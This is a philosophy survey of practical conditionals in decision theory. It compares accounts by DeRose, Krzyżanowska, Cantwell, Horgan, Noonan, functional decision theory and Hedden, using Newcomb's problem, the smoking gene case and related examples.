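When Zack adds "Pete calls" to his beliefs, only the first row remains, so Pete wins. When Jack adds it, only the third row remains, so Pete loses. Both have good grounds for their conditionals, and neither believes anything false. Someone who hears both conditionals and trusts both speakers can rule out every row but the last and conclude that Pete will fold.

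The two conditionals still conflict when Jack has weaker evidence. Krzyżanowska changes the case so that Jack, instead of seeing both hands, sees only that Stone has four of a kind and works out that Pete has less than a 5 percent chance of beating it. Jack's conclusion is then about as uncertain as Zack's, so the conflict doesn't depend on Jack's conditional being better supported.

The story is a problem for theories on which "if A, C" and "if A, not C" can't both be true when A is possible. On Stalnaker's theory, both sentences can be true only if each speaker has a different selection function.

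If Pete receives both messages, Jack's conditional is excellent advice, but acting on Zack's would cost him his stake. Zack has grounds for his prediction only because Pete will decide by comparing the cards. If Pete instead called because Zack had said he would win, Zack would no longer have those grounds.

Bonanno's model, which uses only material conditionals, also yields the right advice for Pete. Pete knows he has the lower hand and thinks he might call, so he believes "if I call, I lose" and doesn't believe "if I call, I win". Zack's beliefs violate Bonanno's independence assumption, because Zack thinks Pete might call with the higher hand but not with the lower. Zack can still use those beliefs to predict what Pete will do, but Pete can't deliberate with them.

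DeRose compares one-boxers to a Pete who treats Zack's message as advice. This is a little unfair to them, because Pete knows he has the losing hand, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem can't see into the box. One-boxers also usually get the million, while a player who calls with a losing hand always loses.

### Whether backtracking is the fault

Dohrn doubts that Zack's conditional depends on backtracking. Zack knows Pete's method, which is to call if and only if the signal shows that Pete has the higher hand. From this Zack can derive "if Pete calls, he will win" without first supposing that Pete calls and then looking for an explanation. DeRose has a fairly good reply. Pete's method links the call to the hand that causes it, so anyone who infers the hand from the call is still reasoning from effect to cause.

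Dohrn proposes a different test, on which a conditional is useless in a piece of deliberation if it is acceptable only as long as the deliberation doesn't depend on it. This explains the card game well, but it gives a surprising result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is just as accurate about people who take one box because they believe "if I take one box, I will get the million". They can rely on that conditional without undermining it, so Dohrn's test doesn't exclude it, although DeRose's does.

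Dohrn also argues that an agent sometimes needs to backtrack. He uses Egan's example, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths but is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Many people think Paul shouldn't press it. The natural reason is that if he presses it, he must have been a psychopath, and so he will die. Sophie's reasoning follows the same pattern, but the seminary has no effect on her health, whereas pressing the button would cause Paul's death if he is a psychopath.

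A causal theorist can reply that Paul is confident he is not a psychopath, so he should expect pressing to do him no harm. This reply is coherent, but it tells Paul to do something he thinks only a psychopath would do. Since the standard counterfactual theory has the same difficulty, the case gives no reason to prefer counterfactuals to indicatives.

In a less dramatic example of Dohrn's, someone thinks he should visit an exhibition only if he loves the art. He reflects that if he goes, it will be out of snobbery, and decides to stay away. His conditional is about what would lead him to go, not what his going would cause. It seems reasonable for him to take this into account if he cares about his motives. A defender of DeRose can say that visiting out of snobbery and visiting out of love are different options for this person, and that he doubts he can take the second.

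### How much "were" adds

In 2012 the philosopher David Barnett rejected both parts of DeRose's view. He asked whether "if you read this paper, you will become a better person" differs from "if you were to read it, you would", and whether a rational reader must base her decision on one rather than the other, and he argued for different answers from DeRose's. He objected, among other things, that DeRose used the concept of deliberation to explain what these sentences mean, which made them implausibly hard to understand. A child can presumably understand "if it were to rain, we would get wet" without having a concept of deliberation.

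In reply, DeRose (2012) denied that his account demands too much of speakers and defended his way of classifying the sentences. He also said that his theory is best understood as holding that the two forms differ in literal content, in ways that affect how they function in deliberation. This makes his position more stable but brings it closer to his opponents' view. If "were" carries a requirement that matters to choice and that "will" lacks, the homeowner's two sentences differ in meaning.

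A stronger objection comes from cases where the "were" sentence is acceptable and the matching "will" sentence is not. In *Future-Directed Counterfactuals, Practical Reasoning, and the Open Future*, Torre adapts one from the philosopher Adam Morton. Sergeant James, a bomb disposal expert, is looking at a patch of dirt that probably hides a landmine. His colleague Sanborn knows that James never steps anywhere he hasn't found to be safe. Sanborn can say that if James steps on the patch, it won't explode. He can also say that if James were to step on it, it would explode. James himself might accept both, but only the second can guide his decision about where to step.

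Torre adds an example about Emily, a substitute on a basketball team, who plans to stay home because all the regular players are available. She can say that if she were to attend the game, she wouldn't be needed. But she would change her plans only if somebody dropped out, so she can also say that if she attends, she will be needed.

These pairs are difficult for DeRose to explain. On his account, a "were" conditional needs everything the ordinary indicative needs, plus the right grounds. The extra requirement can make a sentence improper, as it does for Sophie, but it can't make one acceptable when the indicative isn't. When Sanborn adds "James steps on the patch" to his beliefs, he concludes that there is no mine there, so he has no acceptable indicative to support "it would explode". DeRose could say that Sanborn ignores James's expertise when he says the second sentence. But then he needs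 to explain why "were" leads people to ignore it, which a causal theorist can already explain.

Dohrn wants to keep some connection between the two forms. He analyzes "were" conditionals in terms of the closest worlds, as Lewis does, but adds a constraint based on the Eve example. When "if A, C" is assertable, the closest worlds where A is true must include one where C is true too. This explains why the speaker can't deny that Eve would sin after saying that she will. It also explains why Zack shouldn't say that Pete would win if he were to call, since the closest worlds can include some where Pete calls with the lower hand. But the landmine case seems to be a counterexample. If Sanborn can assert that the patch won't explode if James steps on it, then under Dohrn's constraint Sanborn can't say that it would explode if James were to step on it.

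Torre's two other arguments for counterfactuals are less convincing. In one, a hiker sees a boulder rolling toward some picnickers and shouts a warning. She can't be reasoning from the belief that the boulder will hit them, because then there would be no point in warning them. Torre suggests that she imagines how things would go after each of her possible acts, and so arrives at counterfactuals like "if I were to do nothing, they would be crushed". She does need a conditional, but the indicative "if I do nothing, they will be crushed" would serve her just as well.

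The other argument is about a student, Jim, who has decided to spend the evening studying and is certain that he will. He explains to a friend, "If I don't study, I will not pass the exam." People have little use for an indicative whose antecedent they are certain is false, so Torre concludes that Jim's sentence is a counterfactual despite its "will".

Dohrn gives a reason to doubt this, based on an observation by the philosopher Seth Yalcin. Someone who uses a counterfactual to say what would happen if it were raining can add, inside the if-clause, that it might not be raining, but the same addition sounds wrong in an indicative. If Jim's sentence were really a counterfactual, he could say "if I don't study, and it might be that I do, I will not pass", but this sounds wrong too. In any case, Jim has finished deliberating. While he was undecided, he wasn't certain that he would study, and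 he could use the indicative.

### Sorting indicatives by the inference behind them

Krzyżanowska agrees with DeRose that indicatives can guide choices, but disagrees that backtracking makes some of them useless. One of her examples of a useful conditional is "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog". Buying the dog doesn't make it friendly, but the buyer learns what to expect from the breed, which is enough to help him choose.

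Another example is "If Malcolm wants to have a well-paid job, he should study law". A speaker may arrive at this by imagining Malcolm in such a job and reasoning back to the studies that would lead to it, so Krzyżanowska concludes that reasoning back in time doesn't make a conditional useless. But the antecedent here describes a desire, not an option. DeRose's rule concerns conditionals about what would happen if one acted, and the advice to Malcolm depends on a conditional of that kind, "If he studies law, he will probably earn well".

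Krzyżanowska also argues that a conditional can be useless as advice without backtracking. Felicity thinks she sees her friend Felix in an extravagant purple suede jacket and says that if he wears that jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything. If Felix is still building his confidence, he shouldn't treat this as advice. Krzyżanowska holds that the confidence doesn't cause him to be able to wear the jacket, so the conditional involves no causal backtracking. This is questionable, since his confidence may well be one cause of his putting it on.

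Her own proposal starts from the idea that a conditional conveys an inference from its antecedent to its consequent. Ramsey's test alone can't capture this. Suppose a spiritual teacher says, "If Tom does not practice headstands every day, he will never learn to levitate." Tom won't do headstands and nobody can levitate, so both halves are true and the conditional passes the test. A skeptic will still object that headstands won't help him.

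Krzyżanowska distinguishes deductive inferences, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive inferences, which rely on statistical information, and abductive inferences, which go from a fact to its best explanation. Jack deduces from the cards and the rules that Pete will lose if he calls. Zack needs an abductive step, because the best explanation of Pete's calling would be that he has the winning hand. Krzyżanowska proposes that the conditionals that are useless for deliberation are those that depend on such a step. An agent deciding whether to act wants to know what the act would lead to, and she can't learn that from an explanation of why she did it.

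The proposal also distinguishes two conditionals one might say to Charlie, the man at the Maserati dealership. "If you buy a Maserati, you will be able to afford a five-star hotel" relies on the assumption that he would buy the car because he is rich. "If you buy a Maserati, you will have to pay at least €100,000" relies only on the price list, and hearing it might save him from a bad decision.

But Sophie doesn't need an explanation to reach her conclusion. She could have a table showing that most people who choose the seminary over the army die before 40, and infer that she probably will too if she makes that choice. This inference is inductive, yet the conditional is as useless to her as before. Similarly, the agent in Newcomb's problem can infer that she will probably find the million if she takes one box, because 90 percent of people who did so found it. If only abductive steps disqualify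 a conditional, she can use this one in deliberation, and it supports taking one box. Krzyżanowska leaves open exactly how a useless conditional depends on explanatory reasoning, so she could perhaps say that such statistics need an explanation before anyone should act on them. But that explanation would have to include the cause of the correlation, so the test would again depend on causal order.

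### An indicative that cannot change the past

Cantwell defends indicatives by giving them truth conditions that prevent them from backtracking, rather than by adding a rule about a speaker's grounds. He represents time as a branching tree. A moment is the state of the world at a time, and a history is a complete path through the tree. Histories that share a moment have the same past up to that moment, and may separate afterward. A history is live if it passes through the present moment.

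An indicative "if A, C" is true when C is true in the selected live history where A is true. All live histories have the same past, so supposing A can't change what a predictor did yesterday. Cantwell thinks this makes indicatives safer than subjunctives, which can also be about possibilities that are no longer live. For example, it makes sense to say "If I were to choose both boxes, the predictor might have predicted this", but people don't use an indicative to say that if the future is a certain way, the past is different from the actual past.

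If A is false in every live history, the conditional has no truth value. Cantwell therefore defines its probability as the probability that it is true, divided by the probability that it has a truth value. For an antecedent about the past, this equals the conditional probability of C given A. (Lewis's triviality results, which restrict such equalities, assume that every conditional is true or false.)

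Cantwell's advice about Newcomb's problem depends on whether the agent's choice is still open or earlier causes have determined it. The next table applies his definition to "if she takes one box, she gets the million", using the credences of an undecided agent who faces a predictor that is 90 percent accurate.

| What she takes, and the opaque box | Credence | If her choice is open | If her choice is determined |
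|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million | 0.45 | True | True |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | False | False |
| Both boxes, million | 0.05 | True | No truth value |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | False | No truth value |
| Probability of the conditional | | 0.50 | 0.90 |

If the choice is open, the probability that she gets the million is 0.5 whatever she does, so she should take both boxes for the extra $1,000. If the choice is determined, the probability that she gets the million given that she takes one box is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9, and she should take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends.

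Paul's case also depends on whether his choice is open or determined. In Cantwell's illustration, Paul gives a credence of 0.09 to being a psychopath who presses the button, 0.09 to being a psychopath who doesn't, 0.002 to being an ordinary person who presses it, and about 0.8 to being an ordinary person who doesn't. The probability of "if Paul presses, he will get a good outcome" is about 80 percent if his choice is open, and 0.002 ÷ 0.092, or about 2 percent, if it is determined. Cantwell concludes that short descriptions of these cases leave out something that matters.

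Cantwell's indicative supports the causal theorist's advice in Newcomb's problem only if the agent's choices are open. It is hard to believe that an agent must settle whether determinism is true before deciding how many boxes to take, or that evidence for determinism should turn two-boxers into one-boxers. Lewis's account of the closest world avoids this result. He developed it for deterministic laws, and it holds the contents of the box fixed whichever choice the agent makes.

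The card game raises another difficulty. Suppose Zack thinks Pete is as likely to have the higher hand as the lower. If Pete's choice is open, there is a live history where he calls with the lower hand, even though Zack is sure he won't. Cantwell's definition then gives "if Pete calls, he will win" a probability of only 0.5, although Zack seems entitled to assert it. If the signal and Pete's wish to win have already determined his choice, the probability is 1. Cantwell could say that Zack treats Pete's choice as determined while Pete treats it as open. That would explain why the same sentence is a good prediction but bad advice. But which histories are live doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so Zack and Pete can't both be right about whether the choice is open.

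## The view that a prediction or a twin's choice may vary with one's own

Cantwell's indicatives keep the contents of the opaque box fixed while the agent's choice is open, and counterfactuals on Lewis's standard reading keep them fixed whether or not it is open. In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Horgan (1981) argued that the agent should keep the predictor's success fixed instead. He agreed with Lewis that counterfactuals are vague and that people resolve the vagueness differently in different contexts, but he thought Newcomb's problem was one of the special contexts that call for a backtracking reading.

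### Horgan's argument for the backtracking reading

Suppose the agent takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and considers the sentence "If I had taken one box, I would have got the million". The standard reading keeps the box empty, so the predictor would have been wrong and the sentence is false. The backtracking reading keeps the predictor right, which requires a slightly different past, and so makes the sentence true. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger 2019) quotes Horgan as writing that on this reading "the being's predictive correctness is a more important parameter of similarity" than a long perfect match with the actual past.

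Each reading supports a different choice, so Horgan looked for a reason to prefer one of them that did not itself rely on a counterfactual. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, gives a detailed account of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice correctly.
2. Her certainty does not depend on any belief about which choice she will make.
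3. So, whatever she is going to do, she is almost certain that the actual world is not one where the predictor errs, and she can ignore such worlds when she decides.
4. The standard reading makes her consider a world where the predictor errs. The backtracking reading compares a world where she takes one box and the predictor is right with a world where she takes both and it is right.
5. She should therefore use the backtracking reading, and take one box.

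Arithmetic supports the second step. If the predictor is right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers, and the agent's credence that she will take one box is *p*, then her credence that the predictor is right about her is 0.9*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), which equals 0.9 whatever *p* is.

Eells objected that the second step is circular. He took Horgan to mean that the predictor would be right whichever act the agent chose, which is already a backtracking claim. Horgan replied that he meant only that her certainty does not depend on her beliefs about her act. The arithmetic supports him, since it contains no counterfactuals.

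Levi objected that a predictor can be reliable in a way that doesn't help one-boxers. Suppose that 100,000 people have played. The predictor forecast one box for only ten of them, and nine of those ten took one. It forecast both boxes for the other 99,990, and 90 percent of them took both. Forecasts of each kind were right 90 percent of the time, yet only 9 of the 10,008 one-boxers found the million. One-boxers won $899 on average and two-boxers $1,011. Horgan answered by stipulating that almost all past one-boxers got the million and almost all past two-boxers didn't. The usual versions of the problem already include something like this.

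Coelho (2025), in *against newcomb*, doubts that anyone could have the knowledge Horgan needs. To know that she will act as predicted, the agent must know both the prediction and the act, or know of some mechanism that connects them. Coelho argues that if the mechanism bypasses her deliberation, she has no real choice, and that if her deliberation still matters, she can no longer be sure that her act will match the prediction. But a predictor might succeed by foreseeing how she will deliberate. Her deliberation would then matter, and a long record of successful predictions could still give her good reason to expect a match.

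The third step is weaker. The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right in the actual world. But if she takes both boxes, the world where she takes one is not actual, and the predictor may be wrong there even if it is right in the actual world. A two-boxer can agree that the agent will almost certainly leave with either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and still hold that the predictor would have been wrong if she had chosen differently.

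The same argument would imply that people should give up smoking in the story where a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In that story, cancer is 80 percent likely for smokers and 20 percent likely for nonsmokers. The agent can therefore be 80 percent confident that she will either smoke and get cancer or avoid both, however likely she is to smoke. If that confidence justifies ignoring worlds where her act and her health don't match, she should conclude that she would probably be healthy if she didn't smoke. Nothing in the argument distinguishes a predictor from a gene, so Horgan's conditional does seem to restate the correlation.

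The backtracking conditional would be a more interesting claim if it implied that the choice helps to explain the prediction, but it would also be harder to establish. Pruss (2010) considers counterfactual dependence a fairly good sign of explanatory dependence, and is optimistic that if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, the choice is explanatorily prior to it. A two-boxer, however, will say that what the predictor observed yesterday explains both its forecast and its success.

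### A stalemate over what the agent can do

Horgan eventually conceded that the debate was a "hopeless stalemate", because a two-boxer can consistently refuse to give a defense of the standard reading that avoids counterfactuals. Craig thinks he gave up too easily. He argues that a defense that relies on counterfactuals is circular, since the dispute is about how to read them. It seems fair to demand a defense that doesn't rely on them, but Horgan's own argument meets that demand only if the third step is sound.

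Appeals to the agent's power don't settle the dispute either. If the agent is certain that the predictor is right, a one-boxer can hold the match between act and prediction fixed and argue that the agent has no power to make the prediction false, so the only outcomes in her power are $1,000,000 from one box and $1,000 from both. A two-boxer can argue that the contents are beyond the agent's power and hold them fixed instead. Whatever they are, on this argument, she has the power to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

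Horgan imagined a hungry prisoner who is to be executed tomorrow, to make the one-boxer's idea of power more vivid. The transparent box holds a delicious meal. The opaque box holds a note that will set the prisoner free, but only if the predictor foresaw that the prisoner would leave the meal. The prisoner is completely certain that the prediction is correct. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box". Coelho replies that frightening stakes can excuse an irrational choice without making it right. The story shows how hard it would be to act on the two-boxer's principle, but a two-boxer who left the meal could still think that she had acted irrationally out of fear.

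According to Coelho, who quotes Horgan's later essays at length, Horgan came to think that Newcomb's problem brings two genuine principles of rationality into conflict. He still favored taking one box because he would rather regret missing out on $1,000 than regret being the kind of person for whom the predictor leaves the box empty.

Craig is interested in a predictor who is God. If God could not be mistaken in any possible world, there is no world where the agent takes both boxes and finds the million. Even the standard reading then favors one box, because it selects only from possible worlds. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor who merely happens never to err, since that predictor could still make a mistake.

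### Noonan on what a two-boxer is trying to achieve

The philosopher Harold Noonan doesn't dispute the counterfactuals that two-boxers rely on. In *Two-boxing is irrational*, he considers an agent who has decided to take both boxes but hasn't yet done so. She trusts the predictor, so she expects to find the opaque box empty and leave with $1,000. She can't say that she is taking both to get the most money, because she has believed all along that if she takes one box, she will very probably get a million. Nor can she say that her aim is to get more than nothing, since taking one box would serve that aim too. Noonan argues that the only aim left is to get more than she would get if she took one box.

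He doubts that such an aim can justify anything by itself. His principle is that an aim that can be stated only with a subjunctive conditional justifies an act only by leading, together with the agent's beliefs, to an aim that can be stated without one. Suppose a negotiator is obsessed with making more than a rival would have made in the same position, and believes the rival would have made $1 million. The obsession then leads to the ordinary aim of making more than $1 million. This aim rules out an easy deal for $900,000 but doesn't help the negotiator choose between an honest deal for $2 million and a dishonest one for $3 million.

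The committed two-boxer believes that she would get nothing if she took only one box, so her subjunctive aim leads only to the aim of getting more than nothing. That aim gives her no reason to prefer two boxes, because she can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes only one. A one-boxer can say that the aim is to get a million, and can't see taking both boxes as a way to do that.

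A two-boxer does seem to have another ordinary aim, getting the $1,000 in the transparent box, which she can achieve only by taking both boxes. Noonan could reply that she cares only about her total winnings, but then the question is again how each act affects the total. He also says that an aim justifies an act when the agent can reason that the act will "make it the case" that she achieves it. But taking one box makes her a millionaire only if the million is already there, in which case taking both would too. His principle about aims is new, but his case against two-boxing still rests on the high probability of the million given that she takes one box, which two-boxers have never disputed.

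### Whether a rational choice must fit the agent's past

Viger and colleagues try to derive the backtracking conditional from what it is to be rational. They assume that the predictor's success isn't luck, so some causal process must lead from the agent's state of mind at the time of the prediction to her choice. On their view, a decision is rational only if it coheres with the agent's other beliefs, desires and dispositions. Her psychology is then a common cause of the choice and the prediction. So if a rational one-boxer had taken both boxes, her earlier psychology would have been different, the predictor would have noticed, and the opaque box would have been empty.

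They argue that Lewis's small violation of the laws of nature can't avoid this result. If it turns a committed one-boxer into a two-boxer at the last moment, her choice no longer fits her history and is irrational. If it leaves the prediction unchanged, the predictor is wrong, contrary to its stipulated success rate. If it changes the prediction too, the opaque box is empty.

Each horn of the dilemma is a weaker objection than it looks. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time is sometimes wrong, so one possible world where it errs doesn't contradict its record. An agent who considers an option she has good reason to reject nearly always has to imagine acting out of character, as someone afraid of heights does when she considers walking to the edge of a cliff.

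Viger and colleagues compare the decision to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through, yet a golfer who plans to stop right after hitting it will hit it badly. But the plan spoils the swing before the ball leaves the club. If someone caught the club just after a good hit, the ball would fly just as well. The analogy therefore supports having a disposition to take one box when the predictor examines you, and two-boxers can agree that this disposition would make them more money.

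In another of their examples, a contestant falls ill after the predictor has interviewed her, and a friend takes her place. On their account, the friend should take both boxes, because the friend's choice has no connection with the prediction. They consider it a strength that their account treats the two players differently, unlike the two-boxer's analysis. But evidential decision theory also treats them differently, since only the original contestant's choice is evidence about the box.

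Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view after the boxes are filled and reach a different conclusion. Viger and colleagues can answer that a late change of mind also leaves signs in advance. The comparison with smoking is harder for them to answer. A common cause links the smoker's choice to her health just as it links the contestant's choice to what is in the box. Viger and colleagues explain the correlation, but causal decision theorists already accept that explanation and consider it irrelevant to the choice.

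### Granting the conditionals and taking both boxes

John Martin Fischer questioned an assumption that both sides usually share, that the agent should take one box if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, and that otherwise the dominance argument favors taking both. He claimed that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and keep the dominance argument. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that Fischer's argument, "although ingenious, does not succeed". Fischer answered in 2001 that a free choice is constrained by the actual past.

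One way to develop this answer is to distinguish what would have been true from what the agent can bring about. Suppose the million is in the box and she is about to take only that box. She can grant that if she took both, the box would have been empty. But the box is in fact full, and whatever she does now has to be added to that actual past. Taking both boxes, added to that past, gives her $1,001,000.

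But the two-boxer has just granted that if she took both boxes, she would not have $1,001,000. If she relies on practical conditionals for what each option would lead to, she can't accept this one and also count on getting that sum. To keep the dominance argument, she has to say that the backtracking conditional is true but isn't the one she should use in deliberating. Viger and colleagues raise a related objection, that Fischer's reasoning still depends on the choice and the prediction being independent. So Fischer's position is coherent, but it probably gives the two-boxer little that she didn't already have from Lewis, who also thought backtracking conditionals could be true on some readings.

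### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares change the antecedent from "if I took one box" to "if my decision procedure gave the output 'one box'". They define a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an act. Several brains or machines can carry out the same procedure at once.

Two working calculators both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if they have different designs and are on opposite sides of the world. They agree because they are computing the same sum, and neither affects the other. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behavior "subjunctively depends" on that function. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who writes down what a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. But if a calculator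 in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, their colors are not subjunctively dependent, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

According to functional decision theory, an agent should choose the output of her decision function that would have the best results. To compare the results, she lets everything that subjunctively depends on the output vary with it and holds everything else fixed. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, both players compute the same function. If it returned "cooperate", both would cooperate and the agent would get $1,000,000. If it returned "defect", both would defect and she would get $1,000. She should therefore cooperate. She doesn't consider outcomes in which only one player cooperates, because they would require one function to give two outputs for the same input.

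Cooperating can still be the better choice when the agent is unsure that the other player is her twin. Let *s* be her credence that the other player is running her procedure, and suppose that otherwise the other player cooperates with some fixed probability *r*. Cooperating is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* million dollars, and defecting is worth $1,000 plus (1 − *s*)*r* million, so she should cooperate if *s* is greater than 0.001. This threshold, like Lewis's, is low because $1,000 is small compared with a million.

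### Whether this is only the correlation again

Functional decision theory has a better answer to this charge than Horgan does. A gene that causes cancer doesn't compute the smoker's decision procedure, so the theory holds her health fixed whatever she chooses and permits smoking.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe another case where functional decision theory ignores a correlation. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumor is true will send her a letter if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter arrives and explains all this. Paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But whether there are termites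 doesn't depend on her procedure. If her procedure is to pay, she loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound, and the risk of termites stays the same.

In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, functional decision theory recommends a different choice from evidential and causal decision theory. One box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the other if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Since she can already see the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there, so evidential and causal decision theorists take both boxes. Functional decision theorists take only the million, because if the agent's decision procedure selected both boxes in this situation, the predictor would almost always have left the million-dollar box empty.

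| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking gene | Termite letter | Two full transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | One box | Don't smoke, unless the tickle defense works | Pay | Both boxes |
| Causal decision theory | Both boxes | Smoke | Don't pay | Both boxes |
| Functional decision theory | One box | Smoke | Don't pay | One box |

So the theory doesn't simply follow the correlation. The last column also shows that the agent gives up $1,000 because of the conditional "if my procedure took both boxes here, the million would not be here", even though she can see the million.

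Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal decision theorists should themselves distinguish the predictor from the gene. A causal decision theorist would accept a chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction, but she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since that wouldn't protect her from cancer. This is true, but she can explain the difference causally, because a commitment made before the prediction can affect it and a choice made afterward can't. The argument shows that it is beneficial to become a one-boxer before the prediction, but it doesn't settle whether someone who has made no commitment should take one box later.

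### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

If the agent's procedure returns "cooperate" for a given input, it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. The supposition that it returned "defect" is then logically impossible. As in the five-and-ten problem, Stalnaker's selection function then returns the absurd world, so it would be true both that she would get $1,001,000 if the procedure returned "defect" and that she would get nothing if it did.

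Functional decision theory therefore needs a theory of logical counterfactuals, on which some conditionals with logically impossible antecedents are true and others false. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't have one, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Their formula needs to be given a graph showing what would change if the function's output changed. Computer scientist Judea Pearl's work gives causal decision theorists a way to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for subjunctive dependence. They say finding one may be the largest open problem for their theory.

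They regard the difficulty as technical, because mathematicians reason about unsettled conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. But a mathematician who supposes that an open conjecture is false doesn't know whether that is impossible. An agent who has worked out that her procedure returns "cooperate" has to suppose something she knows is false when she considers defecting. Uncertainty about a logical fact may be enough to begin deliberating, but it doesn't settle what would follow if a known logical fact were different.

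Yudkowsky and Soares consider asking instead, "What if I used a different procedure?" Its antecedent is possible, since people can reason in different ways. But the predictor modeled the agent's actual procedure. For the prediction to vary, she would have to suppose that predictors of her actual procedure responded as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

Soares and Levinstein add that the theory needs a measure of similarity between algorithms. In their version of the twin case, the other player runs "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. The calculation with *s* avoided this issue by assuming that the other player either runs the agent's procedure or doesn't. Real people who choose alike may share only some steps of their reasoning, or may have learned the same habits from the same parents. Without a measure of similarity, it is unclear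 which of these connections the agent should count when she lets the other player's choice vary with her own. The theory is therefore still open to a milder form of the charge that it restates the correlation, because it doesn't yet explain how to decide which correlations belong in the graph.

Neal argues for one-boxing in some cases without relying on impossible antecedents. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as he thinks it would be on a functionalist view of the mind, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the original. Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of 0.5 and cares only about what the original wins. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the original to find the million. If she is the original, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 −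 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, by the causal decision theorist's own standard. Neal recommends taking both boxes when the predictor is less accurate and works from statistical patterns. He also recommends defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an ordinary twin reaches her decision without simulating the agent, so the agent has no similar reason to think that her choice might cause her twin's.

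## Whether a practical conditional states a causal claim

On most of the accounts so far, what to hold fixed depends partly on what the agent's act can affect, which makes practical conditionals look like claims about causes. Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that they differ from causal claims. He thinks an agent should evaluate an act by what would probably happen if she did it, even when this differs from what the act would cause.

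### A window that breaks either way

In one of Hedden's cases, an agent wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock at it. If she does nothing, that rock will break the window. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other one aside and break the window instead, and she will have spent some effort.

Her throw would cause the window to break, and doing nothing wouldn't cause any breakage, so she would throw if she ranked acts by the good results they cause. But the window would break if she threw and would also break if she didn't, so throwing gains her nothing and she should save her effort.

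Gallow agrees that the agent should not throw but denies that this is an objection to causal decision theory. He distinguishes two causal relations. Token causation holds between particular events, as when the throw causes the breaking. Causal influence concerns how things may turn out. For example, whether we catch the bus affects when we arrive. Token causation matters for blame, so if the agent throws, she is responsible for the window and ought to pay for it. Influence matters for control, and whether she throws has no influence on whether the window breaks. A theory based on influence therefore also implies that she should not throw.

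Arif Ahmed makes a similar point in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. An assassin knows that an equally good backup will shoot if and only if the assassin doesn't. The assassin's shot would kill the victim, but in deciding whether to shoot, he should compare two situations in which the victim dies.

"If I do nothing, the window will break" is true and useful to the agent, although doing nothing wouldn't cause it to break. She can't tell from a single practical conditional what she influences, so she has to compare it with the conditional about her other option.

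### An act wanted for its own sake

In Hedden's second kind of case, the act is itself part of what the agent wants. She has an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or sit at home. She cares only about whether she walks and whether dessert, which the cook has already made, is cake or jello. Walking doesn't cause her to walk. Hedden suggests that causal decision theory will therefore ignore the value of the walk, whereas "if I went for a walk, I would get a walk" is trivially true and gives her a reason to go.

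Gallow replies that causal decision theorists have always counted the value of the act. In Lewis's formula, the agent assigns a value to each act combined with a hypothesis about what depends on it. Suppose a walk and cake are worth 4 together, either one alone is worth 2, and staying in with jello is worth 0. If she thinks cake and jello are equally likely, walking is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and staying in is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

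This answers the objection to the formula, but Hedden still seems right that no causal relation makes the conditional about the walk true. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives another example in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*: "If you had played poker you would have played cards", which could matter to someone who enjoys cards and is deciding whether to play poker. Gallow answers in a comment on the post that such a person can describe the outcomes by which card game she plays, if any, and value them directly. She then doesn't need a conditional to get from poker to cards.

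### What remains of the disagreement

Gallow reviews the theories of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce, and finds that all of them either used counterfactuals or accepted a version of their theory that did. They sometimes wrote loosely. Skyrms opened one paper by saying that practical reason should evaluate actions by their "causal consequences", which sounds like token causation. But they wrote much more often about influence and control. Lewis and Joyce kept the word "causal" partly so that people with different analyses of influence could share a theory. Hedden himself says that his only objection to Joyce is about the name.

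One real disagreement is about chance. Hedden suspects that anyone who doubts that acts have determinate outcomes should also doubt the determinate chances that Lewis assumed. If so, he would prefer Joyce's form of imaging.

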